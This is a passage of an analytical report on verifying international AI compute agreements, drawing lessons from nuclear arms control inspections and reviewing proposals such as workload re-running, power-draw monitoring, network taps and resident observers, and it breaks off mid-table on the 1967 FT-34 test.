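
Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. This works only for behaviour that others can see, and they can't see whether a state is following the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military operations.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but became less keen when it realised that Soviet officers would have the same right in American weapons plants. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Vaynman emphasises such political shifts more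 in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

The negotiators settled on posting inspectors at the factory gates. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Joseph Harahan's history *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, describes how this worked. In July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals whose factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's gates, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the fence and measure any vehicle big enough to carry a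 banned item, but they could not enter the plant.

Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it still made the SS-25, a permitted missile of longer range. Its first stage resembled the SS-20's, and it left the factory in a similar canister on a similar railcar. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine, CargoScan, that measured the second stage's length and diameter as the railcar passed through. They could also have eight canisters of their choice opened each year. Those openings alone would have been a weak check. If ten of the 80 missiles leaving in a year had been banned, eight random openings would have had a 67 percent chance of finding at least one.

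CargoScan nearly caused a breakdown. In February 1990, Soviet officials raised objections, including to how the Americans stored its magnetic tapes. On March 1 they refused to let a railcar be scanned. The Americans kept watch over it until March 9, when the Soviets moved it out. Two more left the same day without X-rays. The Americans photographed the first car and had its canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Moscow. Harahan recounts that experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. CargoScan was working by the end of the month. Permanent inspectors had noticed the problem at once, and the right to open a canister gave them another way to check the cargo while the diplomats argued.

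Gate monitoring could also work for AI chips. Inspectors at a data center's loading dock could record the serial number of every chip that came or went, keeping the register current without entering the computer halls. But they would not know whether anyone had trained a model there or sent one out over the network.

### One number from outside the canister

The Soviet Union was also converting old SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, and the Americans feared that some of the new canisters would contain old missiles. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took reference readings from both types in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. At later inspections, the team measured each canister from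 outside. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the reference. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

A tolerance of 50 percent was tight enough to distinguish one warhead from three, and a crude instrument reveals less about a warhead's design. This measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to the Sandia conference paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification*. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors under later treaties reused the detector to confirm the host's declarations that certain objects were non-nuclear.

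Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say AI lacks a measurement like this one. Physicists from both sides could check a neutron count against an objective standard, but no test can show in advance, to every expert's satisfaction, that an AI system will cause harm. They are right about harm, but a pledge on compute is easier to check, and at small sites a sealed electricity meter might be enough. On H100s, the 10^26 FLOP run would use about 49 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone. A site that had used a tenth of that could not have done the run unless its chips were far more efficient. The largest data centers use 49 gigawatt-hours every few days, so a meter there could not show whether the run had taken place.

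### New START's covered warheads

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how each side checked the other's compliance. Each side told the other how many warheads were on each missile and could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect the warheads on their way down. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as inspectors could still easily count them.

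This is the easiest of the nuclear methods to apply to AI. A host could screen off cables, displays and neighbouring equipment, as chemical plants do under managed access rules, and leave only the chips' serial numbers visible. Inspectors would choose which racks to inspect. They would still learn roughly how much computing power the site had, but the pledge would require the host to declare that anyway.

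Negotiators can also avoid a difficult measurement by agreeing on a convention, as they did in New START. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but both countries normally kept those weapons in storage, where the treaty did not count them. The negotiators therefore counted each bomber as one warhead. An AI pledge could likewise assume that each chip always runs at its rated speed, so inspectors would not have to measure how much it is used. The host's total would include computing it had not done, but it would not have to show its logs.

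These inspections stopped when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, and Russia suspended New START in February 2023. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year. The United States did not reply, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that Beijing thinks it too early to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Inspecting China's AI program would require access that China has not been willing to negotiate even for its missiles.

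### Machines that answer only yes or no

Counting covered objects does not prove that they are warheads. A detailed radiation measurement could, but it might also reveal the design, according to R&D World. Physicists have therefore built information barriers, devices that take the full measurement, compare it with a standard and display only the result. Britain and Norway developed one that checks for the right mix of isotopes and lights a green or red lamp.

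The host fears that such a box secretly stores the data, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Letting both sides examine the box helps, but whoever handles it last could still tamper with it.

Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. In a method designed at Princeton, the host loads each detector with a hidden number of counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If a warhead would add 300, 500 and 200 counts at three positions, the host loads 700, 500 and 800. A genuine warhead then produces 1,000 at each position, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape, while a fake produces different totals. The host could try to adjust the hidden counts to suit a fake, so it has to prepare several sets of detectors with the same hidden counts, and the inspector decides at random which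 to use on the object and which on a warhead already accepted as real. CONFIDANTE, a method from Sandia National Laboratories, also gives a blank result for a match.

These methods need one real warhead for comparison, which an inspector might get by choosing a missile at random from an active base. No treaty between the United States and Russia has yet relied on an information barrier.

The AI counterpart uses cryptography. An AI chip could sign a record of its work with its secret key, as it would sign its replies in a location check. The developer would keep the records but give the verifier a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered a record. The developer would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about the records is true, for example that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The verifier could check the proof without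 seeing the records.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit computing better than warheads because computing records are already numbers, but the evidence they rely on is weaker. In a warhead inspection, the detector measures the warhead itself, while a proof about computing depends on records from the host's own machines. The proof cannot cover a chip that never made a record, and it is worthless if someone has extracted the key that signs the records.

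### Daley's feedback loop

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. If inspectors can choose a new threshold each time they ask whether a training run exceeded it, ten well-chosen questions would narrow the size of the run to about a thousandth of the original range. Negotiators could prevent this by fixing one threshold in advance, but the dates of the answers might still show when a laboratory trains its big models.

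Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that such leaks will get worse as analysis improves. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), he considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare training runs above a certain size. An AI system that was good at spotting undeclared runs would also be good at combining harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data to work out the rival's schedule and weak points. The host must also consider what better systems could learn from the same data years later. The Soviet officials who objected to CargoScan's tapes seem to have had a simple version of this worry.

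Daley thinks this creates a loop. The host fears spying, so it hands over less, and the other side becomes less sure that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement in that country use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which make the host more afraid of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The INF negotiations show that states can escape the loop, since the two sides reached a deal by agreeing to narrower inspections. But later analysis could reveal little more from a neutron count or the length of a rocket stage. Chip logs contain far more information, so Daley's warning is more serious for AI than it would have been for missiles.

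Daley's remedy is a design rule he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test the system beforehand for leaks, including those from repeated questions and from combining its answers with other data. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but admits nobody knows whether the approach would work against a hostile state. The approach also cannot control what the rival's spies learn elsewhere. A zero-knowledge proof limits only what its own messages reveal, so governments would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

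Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He points out that almost every country discloses where its nuclear power plants are, and that the superpowers disclosed their missile bases and let each other's inspectors stand close to secret equipment. He argues that with private and secure ways of checking chips, each obstacle to an AI treaty would be no bigger than those nuclear negotiators have overcome. He finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although they have faced few serious attempts to cheat.

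Baker takes the obstacles one at a time, while Daley argues that solving one can worsen another. But both think the work should start before a treaty is in place. Baker would begin with a limited system that governments could expand later, as the superpowers did when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Daley would have experts from both countries test monitoring equipment together. He cites the international group of scientists who developed methods for verifying a nuclear test ban before governments had agreed to one. Their work took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, with revisions after each.

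## Checking what a declared data center computes

Workload verification means finding out which computations a known set of chips has performed. Inspectors need it because a chip count that matches the register doesn't show whether a data center is keeping the pledge. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and its chips look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

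Most proposals resemble a tax audit. The operator keeps detailed records of its computations, the verifier picks a few entries at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work to check the recorded results. The verifier never receives the model or the data, which the operator would refuse to hand over to protect its secrets.

### Record, sample and repeat

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples and slightly adjust the model's weights. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and whatever else is needed to resume training from that point. Anyone with a checkpoint, the code and the right data can repeat the training from there to the next checkpoint without repeating the whole run.

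The operator records the code, the order of the data and the checkpoints, and sends the verifier a hash of each record, so it cannot later alter a record without the verifier noticing. The stretches of training to check are chosen only after the hashes are sent. *SciCheck* (2026), a procedure for checking training runs, keeps the random numbers that decide the sample secret until the operator has committed to its records.

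Two rival governments would each worry that the other had rigged the draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol to solve a similar problem in the design of a network device. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and a computer combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

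For each stretch in the sample, the operator gives the trusted cluster the starting checkpoint, the data and the final weights. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the results. *SciCheck* uses this measure:

error = distance between repeated and recorded final weights ÷ distance the repeated training moved the weights

An error of 0.001 means the two results differ by a thousandth of the change that training made. The checker sets the tolerance by repeating stretches of an honest run and adding a margin to the largest error found.

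Scher and Thiergart think repeating part of a run can verify practically everything about it, including the model's design and its data. The cluster could then send the verifier a single agreed fact, such as whether the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

An operator might present a true record of one run alongside a model that came from another. *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore includes a check that a fingerprint of the finished model appears in the record. Scher and Thiergart suggested that chips could save occasional snapshots of their memory, each holding part of a model. The trusted cluster would test whether only the declared run could have produced those snapshots. They estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

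*Verde* (2025) describes how to find where two versions of a run diverge when a repeated stretch does not match. The parties find the first checkpoint that differs, repeat only the interval before it with more frequent checkpoints, and continue until they have narrowed the difference to a single step. With N checkpoints in each round, they repeat 1/N + 1/N² + … = 1/(N − 1) of the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP and 100 checkpoints, that is about 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s.

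### How many samples a verifier needs

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that n random checks all land on true records is (1 − f)^n. With 1 percent of records false and 300 checks, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has a 95 percent chance of finding a false record. With 0.1 percent false, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3 ÷ f checks.

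The size of the data center affects the formula only through f, because a forbidden run is a smaller share of the work at a bigger site. At 40 percent utilization, Colossus 2 in Memphis could perform about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would be 0.5 percent of that, and a verifier would need about 570 checks over the year. A run that barely exceeded MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be a hundred times smaller and take about 57,000 checks.

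Even 57,000 checks would take little computing power. If each covered 10^20 FLOP, about 450 H100s running all year could repeat the computations, compared with the 1.5 million H100s at the site. The trusted cluster would still need enough memory to load the largest models.

The formula assumes that the operator fixes its records before anyone draws the sample, that the draw is random, and that each record covers the same amount of computation. It also assumes that repeating the computation in a false record always exposes it. If repeats exposed only half of the false records, 300 checks would give a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent, and the verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95 percent.

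The assumption most likely to fail is that the records cover everything the chips did. If an operator leaves an entire training run out of its records, inspectors can't find it by sampling those records, however many samples they take.

### When an honest result does not match

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

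A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests it is handling at once). *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model, given the same input and random seed, can therefore produce different outputs on different GPUs. Over a training run, these small differences can accumulate into noticeably different weights.

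A verifier can allow for this with a tolerance, as in SciCheck. For inference, *DiFR* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares the operator's outputs with the verifier's own calculation. The verifier uses it to judge whether harmless rounding could explain the differences or whether the operator used another model or other settings.

Any tolerance leaves some room to hide information in the outputs, and at a large site even a small tolerance matters. Cankaya and colleagues start from an estimate of 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheat controls every output.

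The alternative is to make the results match exactly. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, tried this with two common programs for running language models in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards, when the chip type, software, model settings and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of the conditions for a match stay fixed while a model is running, so the operator would have to log only one extra number each time, the batch size.

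Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia chip. A verifier might therefore be able to check a rival's work without owning the same hardware. This is good evidence that verifiers need not accept rounding as an excuse for mismatched inference results. The experiments did not cover training across thousands of chips, where a verifier would probably still need to allow for small rounding differences.

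### Work that the records leave out

To look for unrecorded work, a verifier can compare the records with what the chips could have done:

unexplained computation = capacity of the chips − recorded work − confirmed idle time

A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. If its records account for only 2.4 × 10^26, the remaining 1.1 × 10^26 is enough for a forbidden run of 10^26, and the operator has to show that the chips were idle or broken. Measuring electricity use is one way to check that claim.

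Training also has a recognisable rhythm. Roughly once a second, the chips in a large run calculate together and then exchange results, and their power use rises and falls each time. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider could detect training from such patterns.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from inference and other work 97 percent of the time. They then disguised the training in four ways. Software not trained on a given disguise detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and adding a rule raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed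 training by 28 to 69 percent.

The probe has to belong to the verifier, because the chips' own sensors report through software that the operator controls, and the operator could forge the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite an earlier study in which Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used those sensors and did about as well on average, though they caught the hardest disguise only 43 percent of the time.

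Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that the operator had declared and had software flag anything else, instead of teaching the software to recognise training. On one H200, the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Those figures are less impressive at scale. Even if the false-alarm rate held, a site with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test was also limited, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for only about half an hour, and the model was tiny, with 168 million weights.

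The weak point is the reference recording. If an operator includes some training in it, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal and later miss it with no sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training. He compares the problem to proving that a reference warhead is genuine.

A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this approach on simulated data. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The most effective of eight disguises hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a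 false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. To match a run of 10^26 FLOP, a cheat would therefore need roughly 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be harder to leave out of its accounts of computing use. However, the method detects the rhythm rather than the training, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. Nobody has yet tried it on a real data center.

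Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format and the data. An honest operator might have used more energy than it needed, and a cheat could have spent that surplus on hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the chip has left over:

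most hidden work possible = the smaller of (surplus energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (spare capacity)

On an Nvidia A100, the hidden computation could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the chip works faster in simpler formats. The worst case assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheat at once, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed still hid 41 percent. A meter reading on its own is therefore weak evidence of how much a chip computed.

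When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent in the most favorable case. If that limit held at a large site such as Colossus 2, the unexplained capacity over 100 days would still be enough for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Cankaya and colleagues focus on stopping the results of hidden work from leaving the data center. They would put a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every cable leading out of it. Each tap would hash all the data and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the data behind it and show which declared computation that data came from.

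A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, would give the host its own copy of whatever the verifier received, so the host could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also hold data briefly and release it on a fixed schedule, so that neither side could send signals through its timing.

Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published the design in June 2026. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Many of the parts already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange uses taps that can record and timestamp traffic at very high speeds. But the design works only if data can leave the building solely through the tapped cables, and inspectors would have to guard and search the building to establish that.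 The design also cannot rule out very small leaks.

### Hardware that a rival may have altered

All these methods need some equipment that the verifier can trust. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and someone could have altered it during design, manufacture or delivery. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to detect such changes, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Software updates also cannot remove a flaw in the silicon.

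Security features inside AI chips are particularly vulnerable, because the same chip does the work and reports on it. One such feature, secure boot, allows a chip to run only approved system software. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, running safety tests on a model while keeping both the tests and the model private.

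Such features have a poor record against determined attackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's own versions and those of its competitor AMD. If a verifier discovered a serious flaw in the features it relied on, fixing it might require replacing millions of chips.

According to *OVIG* (2026), current cryptographic proof systems are too costly and difficult to use routinely for large training runs. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would suit a secretive host, are therefore more practical for small computations.

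*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center to collect evidence of what the chips had done. A mutually verified data center, which both governments had examined, would analyse that evidence without revealing the secrets in it. Because the verification hardware would only record and hash data, it would be much easier to examine than an AI chip. The two governments would also have to agree on only one trusted computing site instead of hundreds.

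Harack and colleagues mean the Oxford scheme to work under harsh conditions, so they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence services use the same chips for secret work. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "within a few years". Five years from publication would be mid-2030, but no government has announced an effort on that scale.

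Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system meant to work without any chip that both sides trust. Calculations would be re-run in a sealed room at the host's site, so no secret data would leave, even encrypted. Each government would rely on its own simple security hardware, and passive optical parts would control what passed between the two sides. Several machines from different makers would repeat the same calculation, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way.

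This removes a hard diplomatic problem, because neither government has to accept the other's chips. But each side would host the rival's equipment or keep its own on the rival's territory, and both would want guards. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to find its faults.

### Six layers of evidence

Since every method can fail, a verifier would want several that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six such methods, three that use technology and three that rely on people.

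| Layer | What it can reveal | How it might fail | What could still expose the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model that each chip used | Someone breaks the chip's security | Taps record traffic that the chips' reports do not explain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A connection bypasses the taps | Power readings show more work than the traffic accounts for |
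| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Whether declared work is real and accounts for the energy used | Hidden work fits within the error | Chip reports or taps identify the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Anything an insider knows and reports | The few people involved stay loyal | Sensors and taps, which need no informant |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff lie convincingly | Records that contradict their story |
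| National intelligence | Activity at known sites and hidden ones | The rival keeps its secrets well | Unexplained computation at declared sites |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They concede that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make much more progress. The personnel layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

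If each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But a small, loyal team might escape whistleblowers, interviewers and spies all at once. If those three layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6 percent. Anyone who can secretly change the wiring may also be able to defeat several of the technical layers.

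The six layers cover work on thousands of AI chips over several months. They would suit a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach, but not MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which 290 H100s could reach in the same time. Most of the layers also apply only to sites the verifier already knows about, so a state could pass the checks at all of those sites while running its main program elsewhere.

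### Readiness, trust and cost

The four kinds of physical and technical check differ most in what the verifier has to take on trust.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Many chips have some, but they are not secure enough against a rival state | The chip's designer, its factory and its secret keys |
| Network taps | Commercial parts exist; the full verification device is still a design | That no other connection leaves the site, and that its own part of the device works |
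| Power sensors | Tests on single chips and simulated data centers | The meter, the reference recordings and the check that declared work really ran |
| Physical inspection | Possible as soon as the host agrees | The inspectors, and that the host shows them everything |

Physical inspection reveals the least about computation, because an inspector cannot see what a rack is calculating, but the other methods depend on it. Under Cankaya's proposal, the site would need continuous monitoring of its perimeter, its cables, the people who enter and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out. Inspectors would examine the simpler components at random, but would not have to look inside the chips.

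The obstacles to inspection are more political than technical. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers an AI version of the itemised lists that nuclear plants send the IAEA. Data centers would confidentially report their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand such lists.

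According to the Oxford report, verifying data-center computing will need major investment. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion, so his target for a site of that size would be under $310 million, and ideally under $31 million. He also wants installation to take weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers can already supply. The Oxford timetable seems more realistic, because the network device exists only on paper and the power tests used single chips or simulations.

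A delay of several years would make verification harder, because better algorithms would by then let a much smaller site train an equally able model. Harack and colleagues therefore plan to cover small data centers as well as large ones, which would mean installing and guarding verification hardware at far more sites.

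## Telling a real program from a decoy

In the simplest reciprocal deal, each state would post observers in the other's leading AI laboratory. Suppose the United States and China both promise to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP. Twenty American engineers move into a laboratory in Hangzhou and twenty Chinese engineers into one in San Francisco, and both teams report home each month.

If a deal lets observers inspect only the laboratory that a state names as its leading one, the state could use that laboratory as a decoy. It would keep the pledge there and train the forbidden model in another city. The observers would accurately report that the named laboratory had obeyed the limit, but they would have no way of knowing whether a bigger program existed elsewhere and no right under the deal to look for one.

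A decoy laboratory is harder to expose than a fake warhead. A good enough instrument can tell a fake warhead from a real one, but a decoy laboratory can be genuine in every respect except that it is not the country's main AI program. Its staff may believe that it is, in which case interviewing them would not help.

The deal has a gap even without a decoy, because neither country has a single AI program. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu among the companies building China's AI, and the United States has about as many serious contenders. Observers at one company would miss a breach at any of the others.

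### Embedded evaluators

Observers somewhat like these already work inside American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing "employee-like access" to the company. He gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express reports that they get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

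Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. A White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI committed to do the same. The blogger Zvi welcomes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but finds that the laboratories are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Others doubt the evaluators' independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the whole plan, points out that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

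If the host were a rival state, each government could pay its own observers, which would remove the doubt about who pays them, but almost everything else would be harder. A bank supervisor works for a government that can demand records from other banks and prosecute a banker who lies. An American company with a secret second program would have to hide it from that government, its electricity supplier and employees who can resign and talk to reporters. An American observer in Hangzhou would have no such help, because the Chinese government controls the police, the courts and the power company, and is also the party under suspicion.

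The observers would also see less. If American companies hold things back from American evaluators, a Chinese laboratory would hold back far more. When it refused access to something, the observers could not tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a forbidden training run.

Amodei proposes more modest steps for dealing with China. The Indian Express reports that he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors might come later. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. The speed limit seems the easiest of these to evade with a decoy, since observers could measure progress only in the laboratory where they were stationed.

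Critics of AI agreements usually argue that China would cheat, without saying how. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) come closest to the decoy objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American law would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party made sure nobody obeyed it in China, but they do not describe a staged laboratory. They would rather keep the American lead by denying China chips and chipmaking tools, so even a verifiable treaty would probably not satisfy them. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, thinks a deadly AI accident could one day bring Trump and Xi to a deal. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the United States would then have to make sure China had stopped, and that no existing technology could confirm this with confidence. Harris was talking about verification in general, but the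 possibility of a decoy is one good reason to agree with him.

### What a clean visit is worth

Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that China has a hidden program. If it does, its decoy will convince visitors 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, visitors will always find nothing wrong. American observers then visit and find nothing wrong.

Among 1,000 countries in this position, 300 would have hidden programs, and 270 of those would fool their visitors. The 700 honest countries would also pass. Of the 970 clean visits, 270, or 28 percent, would be to countries that were cheating. A clean visit therefore lowers the analysts' estimate of the chance of cheating only from 30 percent to 28 percent.

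Now suppose the United States also searches the rest of China, using satellites, procurement records and informants, with a 60 percent chance of finding a hidden program if there is one. The search would expose 162 of the 270 remaining cheats and leave 108. If it finds nothing, the estimated chance that China is cheating falls to 108 ÷ 808, or 13 percent.

The general rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds:

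new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a program is hidden ÷ chance of the evidence if none is)

A visit that finds nothing suspicious multiplies the odds of a hidden program by 0.9, and a search that finds nothing multiplies them by 0.4. The resulting odds also depend on the starting estimate, which officials in the same government may disagree about.

| Estimate before | After a clean visit | After a search that also finds nothing |
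|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 30% | 28% | 13% |
| 60% | 57% | 35% |

The search accounts for nearly all of the drop in the estimate. Without any visit, it would have lowered the estimate from 30 percent to 15. About nine more clean visits would have the same effect, but only if each had an independent chance of exposing the decoy. Visits to the same laboratory, with the same staff giving the same tour, would not be independent.

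The example may overstate how much analysts can learn from a clean visit, because it assumes that honest hosts always pass. A secretive but honest host might behave so oddly that only 90 percent of its visits came out clean. A clean visit would then be equally likely whether or not the host was hiding a program, so analysts could learn nothing from it.

Observers who live at the laboratory should do better than visitors. If there were a 2 percent chance each month that somebody let something slip, the chance over two years would be 38 percent, and two years without a slip would lower the 30 percent estimate to 21 percent. However long the observers stay, this works only if the people in the laboratory know something about the hidden program.

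### The field test of 1967

The United States once tested how well inspectors could tell real nuclear weapons from fakes. It had proposed that both superpowers dismantle weapons and transfer the material to peaceful use, with the United States giving up 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium and the Soviet Union 40,000 kg. Officials wanted to know whether foreign inspectors would believe what they saw, and how many secrets they would learn. The test, called FT-34, was the culmination of a program that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up in 1963 to try out disarmament measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Project CLOUD GAP*.

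The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results of a test held at four plants between June and October 1967. Teams of two or four inspectors examined 40 nuclear weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, which the organisers had made from training weapons and conventional munitions. Nearly all the inspectors were serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. The organisers gave different teams different levels of access.

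| What the inspectors could do | Real weapons they called real | Fakes they called fake | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
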